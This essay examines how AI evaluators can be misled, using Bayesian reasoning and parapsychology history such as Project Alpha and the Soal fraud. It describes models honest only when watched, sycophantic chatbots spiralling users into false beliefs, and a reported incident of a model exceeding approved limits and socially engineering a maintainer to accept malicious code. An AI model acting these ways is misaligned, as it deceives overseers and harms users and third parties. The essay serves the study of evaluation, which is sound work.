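Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a model would stay honest if it were sure that nobody could check, and starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it would. Over two weeks, the evaluator has ten conversations in which the model candidly admits its mistakes. How confident should the evaluator be at the end?

The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An evaluator might guess that a reliably honest model would be candid in 90 per cent of conversations and an unreliable one in 60 per cent. Each candid conversation then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which is fairly weak evidence that the model is reliably honest.

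A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. If the ten conversations are independent and each multiplies the odds by 1.5, together they multiply them by about 58. The odds become 58 to 9, or about 6.4 to 1, so the evaluator's probability rises from 10 to 86.5 per cent even though no single conversation provided strong evidence.

The error is treating the conversations as independent. A model that is honest only when someone might be checking would also have admitted its mistakes in all ten, since the evaluator was there each time. If the model would have produced these conversations whether or not its honesty depends on being checked, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the right answer is still 10 per cent.

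An evaluator is unlikely to be sure that an unreliable model would be candid in every conversation, but even a moderate suspicion removes most of the apparent evidence. Suppose the evaluator thinks that one in five unreliable models would always be candid, and the other four would be candid 60 per cent of the time. An unreliable model then has about a 20 per cent chance of producing ten candid conversations, nearly all of it from the models that are always candid. A reliably honest model, candid 90 per cent of the time, has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power). The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.7, and an evaluator who began 10 per cent confident that the model was reliably honest should end at about 16 per cent.

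More conversations of the same kind would not help. The evaluator needs a test that the two kinds of model would probably handle differently, such as a task where the model has good reason to think nobody will look at its work.

This can happen without scheming, if training taught the model to admit mistakes in conversation but didn't affect what it does elsewhere. But evaluators can't assume that a model will try to influence people only when someone tells it to. AISI describes an incident from its testing in summer 2026, in which a model went beyond what its testers had approved to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

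Evaluators also choose their own evidence. Someone who has come to trust a model may ask it easier questions, or stop probing once it gives a good answer. The calculation also depends on the evaluator counting the bad conversations. On the evaluator's original guesses, an evasive conversation has a likelihood ratio of 10/40, so one should outweigh three candid ones. It would be the most informative observation of the fortnight, but the evaluator loses it by dismissing it as a misunderstanding.

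### How a rational person can spiral into a false belief

The model in the example behaved the same way whatever the evaluator thought, but a sycophantic model adapts to the user's beliefs, which creates a feedback loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One group has documented almost 300 such cases.

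The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, which means it updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. It starts out 50 per cent confident that a statement is true. In each round, the user says the statement is true or false, choosing at random with probabilities that match its current belief. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one of the evaluator's conversations above.

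An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, making something up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

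An impartial chatbot almost never misled users. One that was always sycophantic misled them half the time, since users ended up sure of whichever opinion they had voiced first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one round out of ten misled users significantly more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one at every setting.

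Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helped but didn't solve the problem, because a truthful sycophant can still choose which fact to report. When the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can find a true fact that supports that opinion 64 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of all the facts support it. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial takes that fact as real evidence for the falsehood.

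Further arithmetic with the same numbers gives a tipping point for the loop when the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic and the user thinks it is impartial. If the user's belief in the truth is above about 29 per cent, the conversation tends to move them towards the truth, and below that it tends to move them towards the falsehood. A user who starts at 50 per cent falls below the tipping point after seeing only three more misleading facts than accurate ones.

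Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often it is. These users did much better, and a very sycophantic chatbot misled fewer of them than a moderately sycophantic one because they noticed the pattern. They were still more likely to be misled than users of an impartial chatbot, though sometimes only slightly. For informed users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that invented facts, probably because the selection was harder to detect. This matches the Anthropic trial, in which the agent steered experts with honest but one-sided arguments.

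### Do the assumptions fit an evaluator?

The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas an evaluator can also read logs, run code and ask colleagues. If the user in the example above also gets one randomly chosen fact from an independent source in every round, the tipping point falls from 29 per cent to about 8 per cent. With two independent facts per round there is no tipping point, and the user tends towards the truth from any starting belief, although bad luck can still mislead some people. The exact figures depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily, but independent facts should still help under other settings. An evaluator is at most risk when the model is the main source of information about itself, as it often is on questions about its motives.

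The user also reveals an opinion in every round, which gives the chatbot something to agree with. Evaluators can often avoid this by asking neutral questions: "Did the change affect the results?" reveals less than "I assume the change didn't affect the results?" But someone who works with a model all day will still reveal a good deal through the choice and tone of their questions. A sycophantic model can mislead in either direction, because it validates whatever the user seems to think. An evaluator who suspects that the model has sinister aims may get a confession that is no better evidence than the reassurance a trusting colleague gets.

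Chandra and colleagues argue that real people can resist no better than their ideal reasoner, but this seems too strong. Their naive user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot claims would never spiral, but would also learn nothing from it, which is a serious drawback in an evaluator. The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without careless thinking, but it doesn't show how often real people would have one.

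*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines the chat logs of people who had developed delusions. The chatbots endorsed the delusion in 29 per cent of their messages, and the users in 15 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. This is some evidence of a feedback loop, but a better fit doesn't prove causation, and a sample of people with delusions can't show how common the problem is.

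Few evaluators are likely to end up in that state. But they could go through a milder version of the same process, and knowing about sycophancy may not be enough to stop it. Chandra and colleagues mention two people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of an evaluator concluding that a model was sentient dates from 2022 and involves Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased conversational model, to test whether it would produce discriminatory language or hate speech, and the conversations moved on to religion, rights and personhood.

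In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document making this case. The company reviewed his claims and rejected them. After he took the matter outside Google, the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. In June he told his story to the *Washington Post* and published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him in July.

The transcript is an example of selected evidence. Lemoine and a collaborator assembled it from several sessions. Early on, they told LaMDA they assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed, and later said it feared being turned off. But a model trained on human writing and dialogue could produce such statements whether or not it felt anything, so they had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and more of them would not have made the case for sentience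 much stronger.

When *Post* reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the answer she wanted. He may well be right, but the same explanation applies to the answers LaMDA gave him.

We can't tell from this case how much the months of contact mattered, because nobody recorded what Lemoine thought at the start. He was also a priest, and said he based his conclusion on his religious beliefs, not on a scientific test. Other people at Google talked to LaMDA without deciding that it was sentient. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president who helped review Lemoine's claims and rejected them, wrote that month that he too had increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent, but he didn't treat that impression as grounds for concluding that LaMDA was sentient.

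Current models converse far better than LaMDA did, and evaluators now have good reasons to ask them about their experiences, as Anthropic does in its welfare interviews. Lemoine's conclusion might be true of some later model, but his method would still be a poor way to find out, because a model without any experiences could pass the same test.

### What long exposure teaches

Many evaluators would object that this makes experience sound like contamination, when experience is how people learn to evaluate models. Someone who has spent a month with a model knows which of its claims are usually wrong, what it does when it is stuck and what kinds of question it handles badly. A newcomer may be impressed by an apology that an experienced evaluator has seen many times.

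The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues partly supports this view. Newcomers liked the warm models most, and their preference shrank by more than half over the month. Participants rated warm and cold models as about equally helpful throughout, so they kept liking a model separate from finding it useful, at least when rating its helpfulness to themselves. An unexposed rater has no attachment to the model but may be more susceptible to first impressions, although reading a transcript is not the same as having the conversation.

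In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, informed users estimated their chatbot's sycophancy more accurately as the conversation went on, and most were not misled.

But experience helps evaluators judge some claims much better than others. An evaluator who keeps checking a model's claims against its code will soon learn how often those claims are false, because each check gives a clear answer. Claims about motives can rarely be checked so clearly. After a month with one model, an evaluator can know that it sounds sincere in 95 per cent of conversations, but not how often it would sound sincere if it were insincere, and the likelihood ratio depends on both. To learn the second figure, an evaluator needs experience with models that have known faults, such as ones that researchers have trained to hide something.

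This makes a change of mind hard to interpret. When a researcher in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave the same idea a higher score three weeks later, their standards may have slipped, or they may have understood the idea better. There was no correct score to show which had happened. An anchor item with a known answer, such as a transcript in which the model definitely cheated, makes it possible to tell. An evaluator who misses the cheating in the first week but catches it in the fourth has probably learned something from the month of contact, while one who catches it in the first week but excuses it in the fourth has become a worse judge of that model, even if they now know it better.

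## How parapsychologists were misled

Like the Duke researchers who rated one idea twice, parapsychologists rarely had a correct answer to check their judgement against. In the 1880s an amateur conjuror gave them one by staging séances in which he produced every effect himself.

### Witnesses at a fake séance

At a typical séance in the 1880s, a small group sat round a table with a medium and watched for signs of spirits, such as writing appearing on a blank school slate. The best evidence for these events came from reports by sober, educated witnesses. A conjuror, S. J. Davey, learned to fake the effects, invited people to watch, and asked each to write down what had happened. In 1887 he and Richard Hodgson published the reports, with commentaries on the errors in them, through the Society for Psychical Research (SPR), which a group of scholars had founded in London five years earlier.

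*Missing a trick* (Wiseman and Watt, 2025) describes one of Davey's slate tricks. He put a blank slate under the table, took it out, put it back and finally revealed a message on it. The trick depended on taking the slate out and putting it back, but most sitters left that step out of their reports and wrote that the slate had stayed under the table until the writing appeared.

This kind of error is worse than ordinary forgetfulness because it removes the explanation from the record. A sceptic who read such a report would have to explain how writing got onto a slate that nobody had touched, something no conjuror could have done and Davey had not done.

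The sociologist Marcello Truzzi writes in *Reflections on "Project Alpha"* (1987) that Davey's sitters included some of the best-known psychical researchers of the period. They believed they had seen real spirit activity that trickery could not produce. Some had already published accounts of other séances, and Truzzi points out that Davey's performances served as an unplanned control group for those accounts. If a witness misreported a séance whose methods were known, readers had reason to trust that witness's other accounts less.

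The investigators lacked a full record made during the séance, preferably by someone who knew which moments mattered. A sincere statement that conditions were strict could not replace one. Even after Davey confessed, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace suggested that he might be a real medium passing off his powers as tricks.

### Uri Geller at the Stanford Research Institute

In the early 1970s the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff tested Uri Geller, an Israeli performer who said he could read minds and bend metal by thought. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, and published some of their results in *Nature* in 1974.

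In one test, an experimenter shook a die inside a closed steel box and Geller said which face was on top. He declined to answer in two of ten trials and was right in the other eight. Someone guessing would get all eight right about once in 1.7 million attempts, so luck is not a serious explanation. But these odds don't rule out cheating, because they would be the same if he had seen the die.

The mathematics writer Martin Gardner tried to find out how the test had been run, and his article in the Skeptical Inquirer (1983) reports conflicting accounts. The ten trials took two or three days by one account and a week by another. The experimenters said that a magician had studied the videotape and found no way for Geller to cheat, but only one of the ten trials was on film, so the magician could have vouched for only that one. A photograph from the 1973 experiments shows Geller opening the box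 himself.

In other trials, Geller sat in a shielded room and tried to reproduce drawings that the experimenters made or kept outside it. The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann later inspected the room and found a hole in the wall that he could have looked through.

Nobody has proved how Geller got his results. Targ and Puthoff believed they had demonstrated paranormal perception, although they conceded in *Nature* that they had never seen him bend metal under adequate controls. To rule out a trick, they needed to film every trial and bar Geller from touching the apparatus. Alcock (1984) reports that most parapsychologists by then no longer thought Geller had real powers, largely because of the magician James Randi's efforts.

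### Project Alpha

Randi could bend a spoon on television, but parapsychologists reasonably objected that this did not show that Geller had used the same method, and that a television studio was not a laboratory. Several challenged him to reproduce the effects under their conditions. Randi could hardly do so openly, because researchers who knew he was a magician would watch him more closely than they had watched Geller.

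In 1979 James McDonnell, the chairman of an aircraft company, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 to set up the McDonnell Laboratory for Psychical Research. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, decided to study people who seemed to bend metal with their minds. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, had already written to Randi offering to help. They applied to the laboratory separately, posing as psychics, and Phillips accepted both.

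Randi also wrote to Phillips with a list of precautions. He advised the laboratory to put only one test object in front of a subject at a time and not to let subjects change the procedure, because fake psychics often make sudden demands to create an opening for a trick. He recommended having a conjuror present and offered to come at his own expense. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, a sceptical account that quotes Randi at length, says Phillips replied that he could run proper experiments without this help.

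The parapsychologists ignored much of the advice in the early sessions. Spoons and keys were scattered across the table, each identified only by a paper tag on a loop of string. *Project Alpha* (Funnell, 2025) describes several of the tricks that followed, and a review of *The Project Alpha Papers* by the psychologist Stanley Krippner (2016) describes another, which involved a window.

| What the staff found | What Shaw and Edwards had done | What would have prevented it |
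|---|---|---|
| A spoon's measurements had changed | Swapped the tags on two spoons after the staff had measured them | Permanent marks on each object |
| A spoon had bent during a session | Bent it by hand under the table while drawing attention to another one | One object on the table at a time |
| A ghostly face appeared in a Polaroid photograph | Exposed the film twice, the first time to Edwards's face | A test photograph taken just beforehand |
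| Objects had moved or changed overnight | Climbed in through a window | A locked and sealed room |

None of this took great skill. The tag trick didn't even require anyone to bend a spoon. No two spoons are exactly alike, so if the staff carefully measured the wrong one, they would see a change. Measuring more precisely made the trick work better, because it revealed smaller differences between spoons.

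The subjects also gained a good deal of control over the conditions. According to *Project Alpha (hoax)*, an encyclopaedia article, they complained about the tags and took them off. Phillips later explained that in this period the staff were mainly trying to find conditions in which the two could show their abilities. This is risky when a subject may be cheating. Suppose a laboratory tries ten arrangements, and a trick is possible in only two. The subjects fail in eight and succeed in two, and the staff conclude that they have found the conditions psychic powers need, when they have found the conditions that allow the trick.

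Phillips did have suspicions. After one of the night-time visits, he telephoned a colleague to say that "a couple of young rascals" had come in through the window and fooled him. He didn't tell his staff, because he could see no real motive for the two to play tricks. A physicist, whom he does not name, also saw at once what was going on, but the laboratory did not take the observation seriously enough. In 1980, Randi sent Phillips a Christmas card that read "You'd better watch out."

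In August 1981, at the annual convention of the Parapsychological Association, the field's professional body, Phillips showed a tape of the sessions and a tape from Randi of similar effects done by trickery. Phillips said that the events were only suggestive and asked for advice. Truzzi, who was sitting next to Randi, recalls a hostile reception. Several people asked how the two tapes differed, and Charles Honorton, a leading parapsychologist, said that such work was setting the field back by years.

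The laboratory then tightened its procedures, and the effects disappeared. Phillips (2015) says in *The Project Alpha Papers*, an archive of articles about the affair, that no fraud took place in these later experiments. The work with the two men ended in 1982.

Even then the staff hadn't worked out who their subjects were. Krippner, who was president or incoming president of the Parapsychological Association for much of this period, visited in February 1982 at the same time as another psychologist, William Braud. Braud looked through a one-way window and saw one of the young men, who seemed to be handling an invisible thread. The two visitors decided that the subjects were part of a hoax and told the staff. One staff member replied that handling the thread was habitual play-acting, and another said that some people with real powers had also been known to cheat.

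The visitors had raised the idea that Randi had planted the pair, but only in passing, and the young men had joked and changed the subject. Randi says he had told them to confess at once if anyone asked directly. Truzzi finds this claim "a bit silly", since experimenters have no reason to expect a cheat to confess and should rely on controls rather than questioning to stop cheating.

Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference on 28 January 1983. According to a US government memo from that year, which the CIA later released, the laboratory testing totalled about five weeks over three years. The memo said the bad publicity need not affect a secret government programme of psychic research at SRI, because that work was very different. It was different in one respect, since the programme relied on an experiment called remote viewing, in which the subject had nothing to bend or swap. But two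 critics had already found another kind of fault in the experiment.

### Dates in the remote-viewing transcripts

In a remote-viewing trial, a group of experimenters drove to a place picked at random from a list. The subject stayed at the laboratory with another experimenter and described whatever came to mind about where the group had gone. After a series of trials, a judge who had not taken part in them visited all the places and tried to match each one with the transcript of the subject's description.

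Targ and Puthoff's best-known series tested Pat Price, a former police official, on nine places around the San Francisco Bay area. The judge correctly matched seven of the nine transcripts to their places. Random pairing, using each place once, would produce seven or more correct matches about once in 10,000 attempts. Targ and Puthoff concluded that Price had somehow perceived the places.

Marks and Kammann ran 35 trials of their own, found no effect, and set out to learn why SRI had done so much better. They obtained some of the original transcripts and found clues to the order of the sessions. Some transcripts were dated, and in others the speakers mentioned earlier trials, such as "yesterday's two targets". The judge's list gave the places in the order the group had visited them, so anyone with both the list and the transcripts could match many of them by putting the sessions in order.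 Marks did this for five transcripts and got all five right without visiting any of the places.

A few such cues can produce a high score. When a judge pairs items at random, the expected number of correct matches is one, however many items there are. So if cues reveal the correct matches for six of the nine transcripts and the judge guesses the other three, the expected score is seven, which is what the real judge achieved. This doesn't show that the judge used the cues, knowingly or otherwise, but the experiment couldn't distinguish a gifted subject from a judge who had noticed cues such as dates.

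Targ, Puthoff and the psychologist Charles Tart replied in *Nature* in 1980. Tart had edited the transcripts to remove the cues and given them to a new judge, who also matched seven of nine. Marks and another critic, Christopher Scott, later examined the edited transcripts and reported that usable cues remained.

This could have happened without anyone cheating. The judge was independent and had not met the subject, which is a good safeguard in principle. SRI should also have shuffled the list of places and had someone who did not know the answers remove everything except the descriptions from the transcripts.

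### Investigators who cheated

All the precautions so far assume that the investigator is honest. Samuel Soal, a mathematician at the University of London, had one of the best reputations in the field, partly because he had spent years testing people for telepathy and reporting that they had none. Between 1941 and 1943 he tested a photographer, Basil Shackleton, who tried to name which of five animals was on a card that someone in the next room was looking at. A list of random digits from 1 to 5 determined the order of the cards. Shackleton's guesses matched the next card in the series, which nobody had yet turned up, nearly three times in ten instead of the expected two. Over thousands of guesses, that was far beyond what luck could explain, and many people regarded it as the best evidence for psi ever collected.

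Soal's precautions looked impressive. He worked with a co-investigator, Kathleen Goldney, invited outside observers, and had copies of the records posted to a Cambridge philosopher after each session. But he prepared most of the lists of digits himself.

Gretl Albert, who looked at the cards in some of the sessions, told Goldney at the time that she had seen Soal changing figures on the sheets, turning 1s into 4s and 5s. Her allegation was not published until 1960. Statisticians could check it, because if Soal had waited for Shackleton to guess 4 or 5 and then altered a 1 to match, the lists would contain too few 1s, and too many of the successes would fall on 4s and 5s. In the early 1970s Christopher Scott and Philip Haskell found this pattern in some of the sessions.

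The decisive evidence came in 1978 from Betty Markwick, an SPR member who had hoped to clear Soal's name. She used a computer to look for the source of his random digits and found that he had reused some sequences. In several places the second copy had extra digits, most of which corresponded to successful guesses. Without them, the scores fell to about chance. Soal seems to have left gaps in his lists and filled them in once he knew the guesses.

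The exposure had taken more than thirty years, and by then Soal was dead. The observers had watched the subject and the cards, and the copies sent to Cambridge contained figures that Soal had already had a chance to alter. The experiment needed someone other than Soal to prepare the list and store a copy out of his reach before the session began.

Walter Levy's case took much less time. In 1974 he directed the North Carolina laboratory established by J. B. Rhine, the founder of modern experimental parapsychology. Levy was studying whether rats could psychically influence a random generator that controlled when they received pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain. They appeared to receive it more than half the time.

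Levy's assistants noticed that he spent a lot of time near equipment that was supposed to run by itself. One of them hid and watched him interfere with it so that it recorded a run of successes. They also wired up a second recorder without telling him, and it showed the expected 50 per cent while the official one showed about 54. The assistants took the evidence to Rhine, and Levy admitted what he had done and resigned. He said he had cheated only recently, under pressure to repeat his earlier successes, but Rhine warned colleagues not to rely on any of his work.

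The experiment looked objective because it was automated, but one person had unsupervised access to the machine. The two cases differ mostly in what happened after someone first became suspicious. Levy's assistants could test their suspicion without asking his permission, and their employer acted on the result, whereas Albert had only her word against that of an eminent man.

### Results that followed the experimenter's expectations

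An honest experimenter can also produce a false result by expecting it. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal began studying this in the late 1950s. In one early experiment, he and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary laboratory rats to train in a maze. They told some of the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and told the others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The supposedly better rats learned faster, although the groups differed only in what the students believed.

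By 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin had statistically combined the results of 345 studies of such effects in a meta-analysis. *Human Performance Research*, a background paper by Harris and Rosenthal for a US National Research Council committee, reports that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.33. The probability of results this strong if expectations had no effect was below one in ten million.

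To picture a correlation of 0.33, suppose half the experimenters expect high scores, half expect low ones, and half of all scores count as high. About 66 per cent of the first group's subjects would get high scores, compared with 34 per cent of the second group's. The 345 studies covered eight kinds of research, including reaction times, animal learning, inkblot tests and everyday situations. The effect appeared in all eight, though its size varied.

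Harris and Rosenthal also pooled studies of how one person's expectations affect another, most of them about teachers and pupils. People were warmer towards those they expected to do well, gave them more material and more chances to respond, and spent longer with them. No single behaviour mattered very much. Warmth correlated at about 0.2 with expectation and nearer 0.4 with the pupil's results. People can do all of this without intending to, so an experimenter can't prevent it by resolving to be fair.

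The bias from a consistent expectation doesn't cancel out as data accumulate, and neither does drift in a rater's standards. Harris and Rosenthal thought new fields were especially at risk, because the first people to study a technique tend to be its inventors or people who believe in it. Parapsychology was much older than most of the techniques they reviewed, but it still depended heavily on enthusiasts.

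The figure of 0.33 doesn't measure how much expectation affected any particular psychic experiment. In many of the studies behind it, researchers deliberately gave people false expectations to see what would happen. And warmth alone can't help a subject guess a card that nobody in the room has seen. Expectation is more likely to affect a card-guessing experiment in two other ways. An experimenter who knows the answer may give it away by a pause or a glance, and one who writes down the guesses may record some of them wrongly. J. L. Kennedy and H. F. Uphoff studied the second problem in 1939 and found that about one entry in a hundred was wrong, and that the mistakes tended to favour what the recorder already believed about telepathy. The remedy for both problems is blinding, so that the person who deals with the subject does not know the answer and the person who records the guess does not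 know whether it is right.

### Why scientists were easy to fool

Most of the people in these cases were intelligent, and many had distinguished careers in physics, psychology or mathematics. That didn't help them much, because scientific training deals mainly with accidental errors, such as those from a faulty thermometer, rather than with people who wait until the scientist looks away to cheat. Schneier (2012), in *James Randi on Magicians and the Security Mindset*, quotes Randi's view that a scientist, however well trained and observant, "may be a poor judge of a methodology employed in deliberate deception".

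A reader commenting on Schneier's article retells one of Randi's stories. A scientist met a man who could make a matchbox stand up on his forearm, apparently by thought. To rule out a trick matchbox, the scientist bought a large supply from a shop and picked some at random. This was a good control, but the trick didn't depend on a special matchbox. The man was pinching a fold of skin under the box and then tensing his arm.

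Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in 1908, when three experienced investigators studied the Italian medium Eusapia Palladino in Naples. She had a reputation for slipping a hand or foot free, so they concentrated on holding her hands and feet. Their detailed report is still well regarded, but Wiseman (1992) reexamined it in *The Assessment of Psychic Claimants* and concluded that the precautions they described would not have kept out an accomplice. He does not claim to have proved that there was one.

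A performer can also change methods. *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps* points out that professionals often combine several tricks, and may "prove" that they aren't using one of them just after switching to another. An investigator who rules out one method in the first trial and another in the second may think that the performer used neither method in either trial. The essay also describes performers treating failures as a warm-up and successes as the test.

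Investigators also took their failure to spot a trick as evidence that there was none. In its first study, in 1882, the SPR tested the four teenage daughters of a clergyman named Creery, and a servant girl, who seemed able to read minds. The physicist William Barrett reported odds of more than 142 million to one against their naming five cards in a row by luck. Other eminent men came to watch for trickery and saw none. The investigators took six years to discover that the girls were signalling to each other, which people can do with glances, coughs or the scrape of a shoe. Observers who don't know a good code will probably notice nothing whether or not it is being used, so the watchers' failure to see one had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

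Reputation made matters worse. Accusing the Creery girls meant accusing a clergyman's children, from a respectable home, of lying. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, the SPR's first president, wanted to collect evidence so good that critics would have to accept it or call the investigators liars, cheats or idiots. This strategy made the case depend on the investigators' character, which was not the weak point, and made it more embarrassing for them to admit a mistake.

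Rapport had a similar effect. Project Alpha fooled Berthold Schwarz, a psychiatrist in Florida, more completely than any other investigator. He wrote a monograph in support of Shaw's powers and withdrew it just before publication. Truzzi, who had never met Schwarz, describes him from others' accounts as unusually warm and trusting, and suspects that the qualities that made him a good therapist also made him easy to cheat. Schwarz also had a seriously ill daughter whom doctors could not cure, and he thought Shaw might be able to help her. He later said that Shaw had encouraged this hope, which Shaw denied.

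Parapsychologists also feared losing a gifted subject. Someone who believes that real psychics are rare, and that suspicion may upset them or suppress their powers, has a reason to keep controls light. Louis Lasagna, a physician who took the McDonnell laboratory's side, wrote that he would "rather err occasionally than miss a real live miracle". Phillips argued more carefully that strict controls from the first day might hide a real effect, so it was better to start with loose controls and tighten them if anything interesting happened. He could quote a letter in which Randi himself recommended that order.

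This plan is sound as long as nobody believes the results of the loose stage. In practice, people find it hard to watch spoons bend for months and keep an open mind about the cause. By the time Braud reported the invisible thread, at least one staff member was ready to explain that a subject caught cheating may still have real powers. No evidence could have overturned that explanation, because it lets a failure to catch the subject count in his favour even though catching him proves nothing.

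### What the parapsychologists said in reply

Phillips accepts that Shaw and Edwards deceived his laboratory at first, but complains that most accounts stop there. The laboratory took advice, imposed strict conditions and reported that the effects had vanished, which is how science is supposed to correct itself. Randi told him in a letter that he felt no obligation to mention the later experiments. Michael Thalbourne, who joined as principal researcher in late 1981 and directed those experiments, was never fooled and believed for the rest of his life that the affair had unfairly damaged his reputation.

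The record supports much of this, though some defences go too far. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, which the SPR publishes, no academic paper ever claimed positive results. But Phillips acknowledges that he and a colleague gave a short paper at the 1981 convention reporting apparent psychic effects that were really tricks. They added words such as "apparently" only after they had talked to Randi and heard a rumour that the pair were fakes. Accounts also differ on who deserves credit for the tighter controls. Thalbourne's colleague Lance Storm says in the prologue to *The Project Alpha Papers* that the researchers took Randi's advice in the summer of 1981, but Randi said that Phillips had ignored it until the convention went badly.

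Truzzi's criticisms of Randi are harder to dismiss, partly because Truzzi agreed with Randi that the young men had no psychic powers. Truzzi was hardly detached, since he had learned of the hoax early and sent a warning to Honorton, who passed it on to Phillips without naming the source. But Randi had called Project Alpha a serious sociological experiment, and Truzzi reasonably asked how good an experiment it was.

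By that standard it had obvious faults. Randi chose one new laboratory, whose director had little experience of such subjects. *Discover* magazine, which hosted his press conference, used the result to ridicule the whole field. Yet Randi had watched a room full of parapsychologists reject the tape in 1981, and had told Truzzi at the time that he was proud of them. The only fraud he definitely exposed was the one he had planted, and he never published a full account of how each trick worked.

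Randi also announced a second hoax, Project Beta, which he said was already under way and would fail if researchers adopted strict procedures. Months later he declared it a success, saying that Beta had only been a test of whether parapsychologists would ask magicians for help. Truzzi suspected, but couldn't prove, that Randi had changed the definition afterwards. Randi could have settled the matter by giving a neutral person a description of the project before announcing it, as he would have expected a parapsychologist to do.

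Randi was also deceived, even though he knew how to spot a false psychic. Dennis Stillings, who ran a small research group in Minneapolis, printed a fake newsletter announcing a grant of $217,000 for work on metal-bending and sent copies only to Shaw and Edwards. Randi didn't check the newsletter and gave the grant one of his annual mock awards, for which he listed the sum as $250,000 and a real company as the donor.

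Critics called the hoax unethical because Randi had lied to honest people, wasted their time and held them up to ridicule. The press estimated that the laboratory spent $10,000 hosting and testing the two men. Some critics thought the American Psychological Association might have expelled a psychologist who did the same, though Truzzi thought its norms on such cases were far from clear. Wiseman writes that the hoax contributed to the laboratory's loss of funding and closure. Krippner disagrees, because the grant was only for five years and McDonnell, who might have renewed it, had died in 1980.

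The best defence of Randi is that open criticism had already failed. He had told Phillips in advance what could go wrong, and it still did. The hoax also gave parapsychology a case in which everyone eventually learned the right answer, which the Geller tests never did. Truzzi himself thought that parapsychologists had some duty to test their own precautions by sending in friendly cheats. Some banks and factories similarly hire people to break through their security, but unlike in Randi's hoax, someone in charge agrees to it beforehand.

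Fraud by subjects remained a problem beyond St. Louis. George Hansen, a parapsychologist quoted by Wiseman, noted in 1990 that every annual convention since 1980 had included positive results from people who had, at some point in their careers, admitted to trickery or been reported for it. At its 1983 convention, seven months after Randi's press conference, the Parapsychological Association resolved that its members should seek magicians' help when studying people like Shaw and Edwards.

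## What controls parapsychology adopted and what they achieved

The Parapsychological Association's 1983 resolution was about subjects who cheat. By then parapsychologists were also arguing about how honest researchers could get wrong answers, and they argued longest over a telepathy experiment called the ganzfeld.

### The ganzfeld experiment

According to Bem and Honorton's *Does Psi Exist?* (1994), proponents used the ganzfeld procedure because they had come to think psi was a faint signal, normally masked by ordinary sights, sounds and bodily sensations. They tried to remove as much of this noise as possible.

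One participant, the receiver, reclines in a soundproofed room. The experimenter tapes half a ping-pong ball over each eye, shines a red light at them and plays white noise through headphones, so the receiver sees and hears nothing with any pattern. In another room, a second participant, the sender, concentrates on the target, a picture or video clip chosen at random. The receiver spends about 30 minutes describing whatever comes to mind, then rates how well the target and three decoys each match those impressions. If the target gets the highest rating, the session counts as a hit. A receiver with no psychic ability should score a hit 25 per cent of the time.

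These fixed odds were an improvement on spoon-bending tests, where nobody knew how often an ordinary subject would succeed. Each session also used its own set of four pictures, so clues to the order of the sessions, like those in the SRI transcripts, would not help anyone identify the target.

But telling a weak effect from luck takes many sessions. In 100 sessions, guessing produces 25 hits on average, but 32 or more about 7 per cent of the time. Each session takes over an hour, and some studies had fewer than 20.

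### The dispute of 1985

In 1985 the *Journal of Parapsychology* published two rival reviews of the ganzfeld studies, one by Charles Honorton, who had done several of them, and one by Ray Hyman, a cognitive psychologist and sceptic. Hyman examined 42 studies from 1974 to 1981 and found that many researchers had analysed their data in several ways. They could count hits, count how often the target ranked in the top two, add up its rankings or use the raw ratings. A researcher who tries all of these has several chances to get a positive result by luck.

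Honorton agreed that this was a problem. He recalculated the results for the 28 studies whose hit rate he could get, using only that measure regardless of how the original researchers had analysed them. Twelve of the 28 were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone should have produced one or two. Two laboratories, one of them Honorton's, had done half of the studies, but the result stayed significant when he left both out.

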